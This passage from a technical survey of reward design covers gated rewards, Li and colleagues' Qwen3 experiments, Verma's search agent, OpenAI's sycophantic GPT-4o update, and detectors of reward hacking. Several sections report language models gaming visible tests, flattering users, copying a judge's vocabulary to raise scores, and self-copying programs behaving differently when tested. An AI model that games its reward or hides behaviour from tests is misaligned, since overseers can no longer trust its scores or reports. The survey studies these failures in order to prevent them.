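The largest safe weight is higher under GRPO than under the simple rule on easy problems, and lower on hard ones. An entry of 0 means that even a weight of 0.001 was unsafe, which was the case from both starting points at success rates of 0.2 or lower.

In an experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, correctness had a weight of 0.9 and an auxiliary reward for any negative final answer had a weight of 0.1. The auxiliary reward imitated a fault in a grading program. A model trained on correctness alone was right 31% of the time, which scores about 0.28 points. Always answering with a negative number scores about 0.13. Training with both rewards still produced negative answers 99.9% of the time, despite the lower weighted sum.

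Other methods, such as MO-GRPO and GDPO, normalise each term separately before adding them, so that a term with large numbers doesn't dominate the total. This favours whichever success is rarer in the group. If four of eight answers are correct but long and one is short but wrong, each correct answer gets +0.62 and the short one gets +1.65. If one is correct but long and four are short but wrong, the correct answer gets +1.65 and each short one gets +0.62.

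This may explain why the evidence on these methods is mixed. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model succeeded at accuracy less often than at the other term. Replacing GRPO with GDPO raised accuracy under equal weights from 37.5% to 52.5%, still below the untrained model's. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the untrained models almost never gave short or negative answers, so MO-GRPO would have amplified the first few that appeared. It failed about as badly as an ordinary sum.

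Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, combine separate normalisation with a monitor. Their reward model compares responses along three dimensions of quality, and the monitor lowers the weight of any dimension that begins to account for most of the variation between responses. They prove that their method rejects a response that exploits one dimension if its weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its weighted gain on that one. Any weighted sum does this, so the proof offers little reassurance. Their trained model won 56.5% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, against 41.9% for ordinary GRPO, but the two methods used different kinds of reward model.

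### Gating the auxiliary reward

A gate pays the auxiliary term only to the extent that the primary term is satisfied. Li and colleagues use

$$f = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $R_P$ and $R_A$ are 1 if the model earns the primary and auxiliary terms and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 1$, which they used in their experiments, a wrong answer scores 0 whether it is short or long, a correct long answer scores 0.5 and a correct short one scores 1. In a group with no correct answers, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from them, so short wrong answers can no longer gain ground there.

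Li and colleagues prove that the gate reverses the earlier result in their three-behaviour model. The primary-favouring behaviour takes over from any starting point and for any positive $\lambda$, provided $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$.

They then trained two sizes of Qwen3 on maths with different scores. In one task, the auxiliary reward paid for answers under 200 tokens. In the other, it paid for negative answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct:

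| Score used in training | Short answers, 1.7B | Short answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two terms | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
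| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the short-answer reward, the larger model reached 0.581 with the gate and 0.220 with the equal sum. The equal sum cut its answers to an average of 9 tokens, too few for any working. The gate cut them to 175 tokens, from 310 with training on correctness alone. The small weight worked in one case out of four, the larger model with negative answers, so a designer who had tested only that case would have thought it safe.

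The same pattern appeared when the models wrote programs. One auxiliary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. When the rewards were added with equal weight, 98% of the smaller model's programs exited almost immediately, and none of its attempts solved a problem. With the gate, its pass@4 was 0.335, about the same as with correctness alone.

Scoring by the lower of the two terms is equivalent to multiplying them when each is 0 or 1. It failed in three of the four cases, so a product isn't always as good as a gate. A correct but long answer earns nothing under a product and half a point under a gate. On the short-answer task, the first answers to earn any reward were probably lucky guesses, and the model learned to guess. Only answers that are both correct and short earn reward under the product, and 20.5% of the larger model's answers were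 both, compared with 33.2% of the gate-trained model's. The gate-trained model therefore scores higher even on the product, but training on the product did not find that better behavior. Floreano and Mondada's robot had less of this difficulty because its factors could take any value from 0 to 1.

Even with a gate, the reward can favour a short method that succeeds less often than a long one. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct short answer scores twice as much as a correct long one. If working at length succeeds 30% of the time and a short guess succeeds 20% of the time, the long method averages 0.15 points and the guess averages 0.20. In general, the short method scores higher on average if its success rate is more than $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the long method's. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that both behaviours have the same chance of earning the two terms together. The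 trade-off may also explain why the gate reduced pass@4 by 3 to 5 percentage points on the short-answer task. A smaller $\lambda$ would reduce this risk but weaken the incentive to be brief.

The designer also has to decide which term controls the gate. Li and colleagues propose a test for cases where this isn't obvious. They train the model briefly on each term alone and choose the term that changes its behaviour least, because they expect a shortcut to usually look very unlike the model's normal output. The test selected correctness every time, but all the auxiliary rewards were artificial and had easy shortcuts. If the primary term had a shortcut, the gate would reward the model for taking it.

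### Five terms for a search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes meeting the same problem outside a designed test. He was training a language model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Rewarding only correct answers had given disappointing results, so he added four terms:

$$R = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

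$F_1$ measures how well the answer's words match the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved text. The remaining terms penalize making many tool calls, repeating similar searches and issuing malformed commands.

At step 500, an average of about 26.8% of held-out questions had exactly correct answers. By step 1,000 that share had fallen to 19.9%, while the training score was about 0.50 and grounding was 88%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again by step 1,416. He concluded that the form of the reward was at fault and that changing the weights would only move the problem elsewhere.

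He writes that the agent learned to search a lot to collect points, but in his timeline, it made about one query per question at step 1,000. A penalty on tool calls would encourage making just one query, which is too few for questions that need facts from two documents.

Verma's repair was a smooth gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times\text{auxiliary terms}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

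The multiplier is 0 when $F_1$ is 0, 0.17 when $F_1$ is 0.3, and 0.73 when $F_1$ is 1. A partly correct answer therefore earns part of the auxiliary reward, which gives the model some guidance before it can answer fully.

The penalties are inside the gate too, so an agent that gets the answer completely wrong loses no points for its searches, however many it makes. If the answer is right and the penalties add up to more than 1.37 points, the total is negative, and the agent would have scored higher with a completely wrong answer. Verma doesn't state the weights, so it is unclear whether this could happen in his system. A designer could avoid the problem by capping the penalties, or by leaving those for unsafe or expensive actions outside the gate.

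He reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but his experiments on removing parts of the reward support a weaker claim:

| Change to the reward | Verma's result |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | Collapsed, with excessive tool calls |
| All five terms, no gate | Survived, but performed worse |
| Gate with a fixed weight | Worst of the structural changes |
| Gate without grounding | Ran out of memory at about step 618 |
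| Gate without the cost penalty | Paused at about step 250 |
| Gate without the redundancy penalty | Not yet run |

The first result shows that leaving out auxiliary terms can also cause problems. The third shows that the form of a gate matters as well as its presence. The last three don't establish which terms are necessary.

Verma's scores also call for caution, because two evaluations of another version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and he says he has not found the reason. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. He considers the ranking of his agents reliable but the absolute scores unsettled.

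For a gate to work, the system must also earn the primary term some of the time. If almost every answer is wrong, almost no reward gets through and the bootstrap problem returns. Verma suggests first training the model on worked examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

### The case for adjusting the weights

AlphaEvolve is Google's system for evolving computer programs, with language models proposing the changes. *Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud's guidance for AlphaEvolve users, considers a score of the form $w_1S_1 + w_2S_2 + w_3S_3$ and warns that the system may raise only one part because it is easy to raise. It recommends lowering that part's weight and allowing two or three trial runs to calibrate. If a penalty has no effect on the programs, it recommends raising the penalty substantially.

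This advice makes more sense for evolved programs than for language models in training. With a fixed test and fixed random seeds, which the guidance also recommends, a program gets the same score on every trial. It either does the task or doesn't, so the comparison doesn't depend on $\rho$. If the task is worth 10 points and the auxiliary terms can total at most 9, any program that does the task outranks any program that doesn't.

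That guarantee holds only if the auxiliary terms have a known maximum and a program either completes the task or fails it. If the primary term gives partial credit, a program can still give up a little of it for a large auxiliary gain. The weights also can't help the search find its first working program. Until it finds one, the auxiliary terms alone determine which programs survive.

Language models face problems of varying difficulty, and a single weight has to serve for all of them. Li and colleagues trained the smaller model with the negative-answer reward at weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and at every weight it ended up giving nearly 100% negative answers. Lower weights only delayed this. But their evidence against small weights comes from GRPO, whose normalisation can cancel a weight. The variant Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, and its threshold in their three-behaviour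 model is $\rho$. They tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so a small weight might have worked with it.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also doubt that weights are enough for image generators, because the highest achievable reward varies by prompt. They compare each image with the Pareto front for its own prompt. When Li and colleagues adapted this method to their maths tasks, it failed in all four cases. The method moves each response towards the front, but a short wrong answer can already be on it.

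Raising a penalty can also make doing nothing the best option, as it did for the room-driving robot. If programs keep violating a constraint, Google's fallback is to state in the problem description that such solutions are "invalid regardless of score". This in effect replaces the penalty with a hard constraint, but the description only instructs the language model that proposes programs. Unless the scoring code also rejects violations, a program that violates the constraint can still score highest.

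Verma's claim that new weights only move the fault elsewhere is therefore too strong when the score is bounded and the test is repeatable. However, two or three trial runs are too few to show that a weight is safe across tasks of varying difficulty.

### An extra reward for GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, showed how an added reward can weaken an existing one. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions.

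In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The explanation fits the argument about terms being rewarded separately, since agreeing with a user is often easier than being right and either can earn a thumbs-up. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought that several changes that had looked beneficial individually might have contributed in combination. OpenAI did not publish the formula or the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a smaller weight on the ratings would have been enough.

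## Detecting a score earned the wrong way

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o only after it had reached users. Designers can often find such faults sooner if they check more than the total score, and checking takes the least effort before any training begins.

### Scoring behaviours by hand

A designer can write down a few behaviours, rank them from best to worst, estimate the fitness terms for each and calculate the scores. If the scores rank the behaviours differently, the fitness function has a fault. The list should include some good behaviours and some unintended ones that often score highest: standing still, ending the episode early, and maximising one term at the expense of the rest.

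The room-driving robot's original table had only three behaviours. The version below adds a slow driver, a robot that drives flat out and hits everything, and a robot that charges at a wall and tips over after three seconds, which ends the trial. As before, speed has a weight of +10 and energy a weight of −4. The designer's favourite comes first:

| Behaviour, best to worst | Speed | Collisions | Energy | Score with collisions at −0.5 | Score with collisions at −2 |
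|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives well | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Drives slowly | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spins on the spot | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Drives flat out | 1.0 | 12 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −17.6 |
| Tips over after 3 seconds | 1.0 | 1 | 0.8 | **6.3** | **4.8** |

The behaviour the designer likes least scores highest at both settings. Speed and energy are averaged only over the time the robot runs, so three seconds at full speed score the same as a full minute at full speed. Averaging over the whole minute would lower this robot's score to −0.2 or −1.7, depending on the setting. If the designer also measured distance covered instead of wheel speed, driving well would score highest at both settings.

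In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this kind of comparison "the most powerful method I'm aware of" for finding a misaligned reward. In one of his examples, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for each step towards a goal. The agent could keep earning points by moving back and forth, as with the crowd-navigation robot's points for getting closer, so a behaviour that never finishes also belongs on the list.

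The method covers only failures someone has already imagined. Few people would have thought of Krcah's pole with heavy blocks on top before seeing it.

### How experts get rewards wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students, design a reward for a small simulated task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

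Of the 30 final rewards, 16 (53%) failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the true aim. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked in every layout, so a designer who tried only an easy layout would have missed many of the faults.

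One participant assigned 1.0 to being fed and not thirsty, which they considered the best state, and −1.0 to being hungry and thirsty, which they considered the worst. They assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. The optimal policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A rough hand calculation shows why. In the worst layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water:

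- Staying at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and −1.0 on about one step in eleven, when the agent is thirsty. The average is about 0.18 per step.
- A successful trip earns about 2.7 points on the way to the food, 10 while eating and −9 on the way back. That is 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

Even the successful trip needs luck, since the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again.

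The participant had ranked the four states sensibly but hadn't added up the rewards over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose reward values by judging how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Scoring behaviours by hand helps because the designer has to add up the rewards over a whole episode.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Most designers train an agent, see what it does and adjust the reward. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. This method can produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used.

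Researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1, was between 0.04 and 0.12. They also compared rankings of 107 functions across four algorithms. Five of the six pairwise correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25.

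In the most extreme case, agents trained on the same reward stayed fed for about 46 steps per episode with the DDQN algorithm and almost none with A2C. In 30 more runs, the DDQN average was lower, probably below 37 steps, but still significantly better than A2C's. The drop suggests that the original averages, each from ten agents, contained considerable noise, which would also make the rankings look less similar than they are.

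Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their final reward. They counted a reward as overfitted if one the participant had tried earlier beat it by a margin of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with at least one of three standard algorithms. That margin is only four steps per 200-step episode. A reward could therefore count as overfitted even if it was the best for two algorithms and slightly worse for the third. All the experiments used the same small task.

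Designers should train more than one algorithm on a reward before trusting it. A poor result with the second algorithm doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because the algorithm may have learned badly. Scoring behaviours by hand avoids this ambiguity because it involves no learning.

### Measuring agreement with a ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of rankings into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some recorded behaviours, the reward function scores the same ones, and the coefficient compares the two orders pair by pair:

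$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders, $X_0$ is the number tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. Perfect agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

The ranking can include gambles. In one of their examples, a drive scores 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 4, so it scores higher than a parked one, though most people would probably prefer the parked car. If so, one of the six pairs among these four options is reversed, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Including the gamble tests the same attitude to risk as the indifference points Knox and colleagues calculated.

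For the six room-driving behaviours, 7 of the 15 pairs agree with the designer's ranking at either collision weight, so the coefficient is −0.07 in both cases. However, the good driver ranks above the spinner only under the lighter penalty. The coefficient doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every pair equally, whereas the outcome of a search depends mainly on which behaviour ranks first. With both repairs and the heavier penalty, the coefficient rises to 0.87. The only pair still out of order is the two worst behaviours, which matters little.

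Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the food-and-water task. Participants saw a ranking of 12 recorded episodes and repeatedly chose between two reward functions, so guessing would pick the one that trained better agents 50% of the time. They picked it 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart. Their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale.

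However, the ranking that was supposed to come from a domain expert came from the task's own measure of success. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but not that an expert's ranking would be correct. The times also don't include ranking the episodes.

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged which video clip was better in each of 148 pairs, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see how their weights scored the clips, and six also saw the coefficient.

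Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were small. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which means that one of the five participants had a lander that succeeded almost every time, while the other four had landers that almost never did. One more participant with a successful lander would have doubled the average. Tuning was slow in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

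The coefficient still depends on which episodes people rank. Muslimani and colleagues recommend recording varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. But if nobody records a robot tipping over, even a perfect coefficient provides no information about that behaviour.

### Watching the training run

Once training starts, the designer should log every term separately, because a rising total can hide a falling term. Yuan and colleagues and Verma both found that accuracy fell while the total rose in their language models. Knox suggests keeping the reward for the task itself separate from any reward added to guide learning, and plotting both. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers, and at least 13 rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. They examined eight of these closely, and none explicitly described which part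 of the reward was for the task and which was added to guide learning.

Logging each term separately is not always enough to detect a score earned the wrong way. Suppose the room-driving robot switches from driving well to spinning under the heavier collision penalty. The total rises from 2.0 to 4.4, the collision term improves from −4 to 0, and the energy term improves from −2 to −1.6. Only the speed term falls, from 8 to 6. Together, these changes look like those of a robot driving more carefully. A held-out measure, one that is not part of the score, would reveal the switch if it recorded the ground covered, which falls to zero.

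A rising score can also be a warning when the held-out measure stays flat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language-model system that revised its own instructions using another model as a judge. One revision, which only copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, raised the judge's pass rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

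Held-out measures can also give wrong results. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, kept some tests hidden from the models so that programs that gamed the visible tests would fail the hidden ones. However, some legitimate programs failed the hidden tests, and at least one program that gamed the visible tests passed both sets. A measure also stops being held out if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until the measure looks good, because the designer is then optimising the measure by hand.

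Two further checks need extra training runs. The first is to train briefly on each term alone, as Li and colleagues did to choose the term that controls their gate. A robot trained only on wheel speed may start to spin, and one trained only to save energy will stand still. This shows which behaviours each term encourages, but it can miss those that score well by compromising between terms. The robot that spins at 60% of full speed is not the best on any of the three terms, but its total score is higher than the good driver's under the heavier penalty.

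The other check is to vary the weights and look for sudden changes in behaviour. With the collision weight at −0.5, doubling the energy weight from −4 to −8 leaves the good driver ahead of the spinner, by 3.0 to 2.8. With the energy weight at −4, doubling the collision weight to −1 puts the spinner ahead, by 4.4 to 4.0. The collision weight therefore needs more care. The hand-scored table gives the same information without training, but only for behaviours already in it. Even if behaviour changes smoothly as the weights vary, a stronger agent may find something new at the same weights.

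### Inspecting the winner

After training, the most useful check is to watch what the controller does. Krcah's creatures scored as excellent jumpers, but when he watched them he saw that they weren't. A near-perfect score that comes early is also suspicious. Feldt's brake controllers got one by overflowing the force calculation.

If the behaviour looks odd, the designer can check whether the score encourages it. Knox and colleagues suggest editing the recorded episode as little as possible to remove the unwanted part, then scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. They found no blatant loopholes in the published driving rewards, perhaps because the designers had noticed and fixed them. Designers are more likely to miss subtle loopholes, since a car that hugs the centre of a racetrack still finishes the course.

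Looking inside a controller can also help reveal that it earned its score the wrong way. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other object. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

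New test cases can expose a controller that relies on a regularity in the old ones, and a second simulator can expose one that exploits faults in the first simulator's physics. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells, to save computation. Evolution produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the floor between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, which gave the robots extra energy that moved them along. In a simulator with smaller time steps, they probably would not have moved.

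A lower score in the second simulator doesn't always mean that the controller exploited a fault in the first, because a controller that does the task as intended may also be tuned to details of the first simulator. Two simulators can also share a fault, so a controller that exploits it may score well in both.

A controller can behave differently when it is being tested. Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

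Ofria made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster about half the time. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment.

Human observers can also miss a score earned the wrong way. A second camera or a force sensor in the fingers might have exposed the robot that only seemed to grasp an object, but more footage from the same angle would not have.

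### Automated detectors

Nobody can watch millions of training episodes, so researchers have tried to automate the search for suspicious ones. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested detectors on 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated bodies. The detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged actually involved hacking. Shihab notes that false alarms and systems that adapt to the detector make countermeasures harder in practice.

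*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a detector against an opponent. The method is for language models scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. One language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores without being caught. A second network, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activity instead of its score.

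The reward model's score barely distinguished good answers from exploits. On 500 of each, all scoring above 0.85, it averaged 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average estimate of the probability that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

The table shows the Auditor's errors with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

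| Kind of exploit | Good answers wrongly flagged | Exploits missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Padding answers to make them longer | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Gaming the tests of a program | 5.6% | 5.2% |

These rates may be optimistic. In another test, the Auditor ranked a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen exploit only 82% of the time on average. A detector with the error rates in the table would score at least 85% on this test, even for sycophancy, so the two results must come from different sets of answers.

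False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when exploits are rare. Before reinforcement learning, Llama gamed the tests in 3.8% of its programs. At the rates in the table, the Auditor would flag about 90 of 1,000 such programs, and 54 of those would be false alarms. Late in an unchecked training run, most high-scoring programs were exploits, so most alarms would be correct.

When Beigi and colleagues used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers, test gaming fell from 56.9% of programs to 18.4%, which is still almost five times the rate before training.

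The Auditor also works best on the kind of exploit it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding fairly well, and vice versa, with ranking scores of 75% to 77%. Scores fell to between 55% and 62% when an Auditor trained on either of these was applied to test gaming, or the reverse, where guessing gives 50%. The method needs access to the internals of a reward model that stays fixed during training. It can also miss faults in human preferences, because it treats the answers people preferred as examples of good ones.

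Exploits carried over between tasks more readily than detection did. When a model was trained only to game programming tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded it for agreeing with users. A held-out measure should therefore cover some behaviour that no term in the score measures.

Other detectors estimate when the cheating began, so that the designer can return to an earlier version. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this approach on six training runs. General-purpose coding agents often detected that a model was cheating but did not reliably identify when it had started. Some flagged it too early because of superficial signs, and others only after the shortcut had become dominant. A specialised detector identified the start more accurately, but six runs are too few to show how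 well it would work elsewhere.

Detectors are hard to compare because each group has tended to use its own examples. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from 11 public datasets and can hold back whole datasets to test whether a detector has learned more than the quirks of one source. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids disputed labels by building known exploits into text games. A program can then check with certainty whether a model used one of these exploits, but not whether it used one that nobody planted.

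## Scoring designs that close the loopholes

A designer who finds a fault in a score usually adjusts the weights and trains again. Several designs instead change how the terms enter the score, so that certain faults can't occur whatever the weights are. Each guarantee depends on conditions that often don't hold in practice.

### A weight that sets itself

A designer who subtracts 2 points per collision often has a limit in mind, such as one collision a minute. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the limit directly. Let $J_R$ be the expected return from the ordinary reward terms, $J_C$ the expected number of collisions, and $b$ the limit. The problem is then

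$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

The Lagrangian method puts the collisions back into a weighted sum, but with a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training:

$$L = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - b), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_C - b)\bigr)$$

The weight rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls while the robot stays below it. The step size $\beta$ controls how fast.

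Suppose a robot can drive at any speed $v$ from 0 to 1, earns $10v$ points and has $4v^2$ collisions a minute. The limit is one collision a minute. For a given weight, the best speed is $1.25/\lambda$, or full speed if that comes to more than 1. With a step size of 0.5, training goes as follows:

| Round | Weight on collisions | Best speed | Collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
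| 2 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| Eventually | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The designer did not have to choose the weight of 2.5. If the designer later doubles the reward for speed, the weight rises to 5 and the robot still drives at half speed. With a fixed weight of 2.5, it would drive at full speed and have four collisions a minute.

The limit applies to an average, however, and at every moment the learner is still maximising a weighted sum. The reckless, moderate and motionless robots scored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on speed and care. If the designer wants the fastest robot with a care score of at least 4, the moderate one is the right choice. But the reckless robot has the best total when the weight on care is below 1, and the motionless robot has the best total when it is above 1, so the method switches between those two. If it spends 60%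 of the time on the reckless robot and 40% on the motionless one, average care is exactly 4, even though the reckless robot breaks the limit every time it drives. Discarding every behaviour with a care score below 4 and choosing the fastest of the rest would select the moderate robot.

### Eleven limits and three rewards

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues trained walking controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. The conventional score they used for comparison had twelve reward terms. They kept three, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly, and expressed the rest as eleven limits. Some limits cap the probability of an event, such as the trunk touching the ground, and others cap an average, such as the speed at which a foot slides during contact.

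The designer now specifies fourteen things instead of twelve, but the limits have physical meanings, and the designer can take some of them from the file that describes the robot. Between robots, Kim and colleagues changed only the torque weight, out of three reward weights, and some limits that depend on the robot's build.

Kim and colleagues used a logarithmic barrier instead of a changing multiplier. For each limit $d$ on a cost $J_C$, the learner also maximises $\log(d - J_C)/t$, where $t$ sets the steepness. The barrier's slope doubles whenever the remaining margin halves, so the incentive to reduce the cost is strongest just inside the limit. The logarithm is undefined once the robot breaks the limit, which an untrained robot does constantly. They therefore set each limit slightly above the robot's current cost and tightened it as the robot improved.

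Two of the four-legged robots walked outdoors on stairs, slippery slopes and unstable planks. In about 25 minutes of sensor data from one of them, the violation rates for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2%, all below the 2.5% limit. The check covered only quantities the robot's sensors could measure directly, so it doesn't show whether the feet stayed within their sliding limit.

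Kim and colleagues also wrote out a complete tuning session for a simple walking task. The robot started with two rewards, and its body hit the ground too often, its feet slipped and it didn't trot. They fixed these problems once with extra penalties and once with limits:

| | Penalties | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of tuning | 9 | 3 |
| Final velocity reward | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Foot sliding speed (m/s) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
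| Mismatch with a trot | 0.03 | 0.024 |

Stopping body contact with penalties took three tries, at weights of 1, 100 and 10,000. A penalty weight of 10,000 on slipping then reduced the velocity reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so that weight had to be lowered. With limits, each problem took one round. This comparison comes from a single session that the method's developers chose, and a designer who had started the penalties near 10,000 would have needed fewer rounds.

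On the main walking task, however, the constrained controller followed commands less accurately than the controller trained on the twelve-term score, with an error of 0.498 compared with 0.359. Kim and colleagues attributed the gap to the squared error in their tracking reward. When they switched to a bell-shaped reward and adjusted the weights, the constrained controller's error fell to 0.367.

### Losing future rewards

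Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, introduced the method that the simulated lunar robot later used, in which breaking a limit reduces the rewards still to come. The name stands for Constraints as Terminations. At each time step, the probability that the learner treats the episode as over is

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i$ is the highest probability allowed for that limit. The simulation itself continues, so the robot can learn to recover. For knee or body collisions, $p_i = 1$. For softer limits, such as torque limits, $p_i$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

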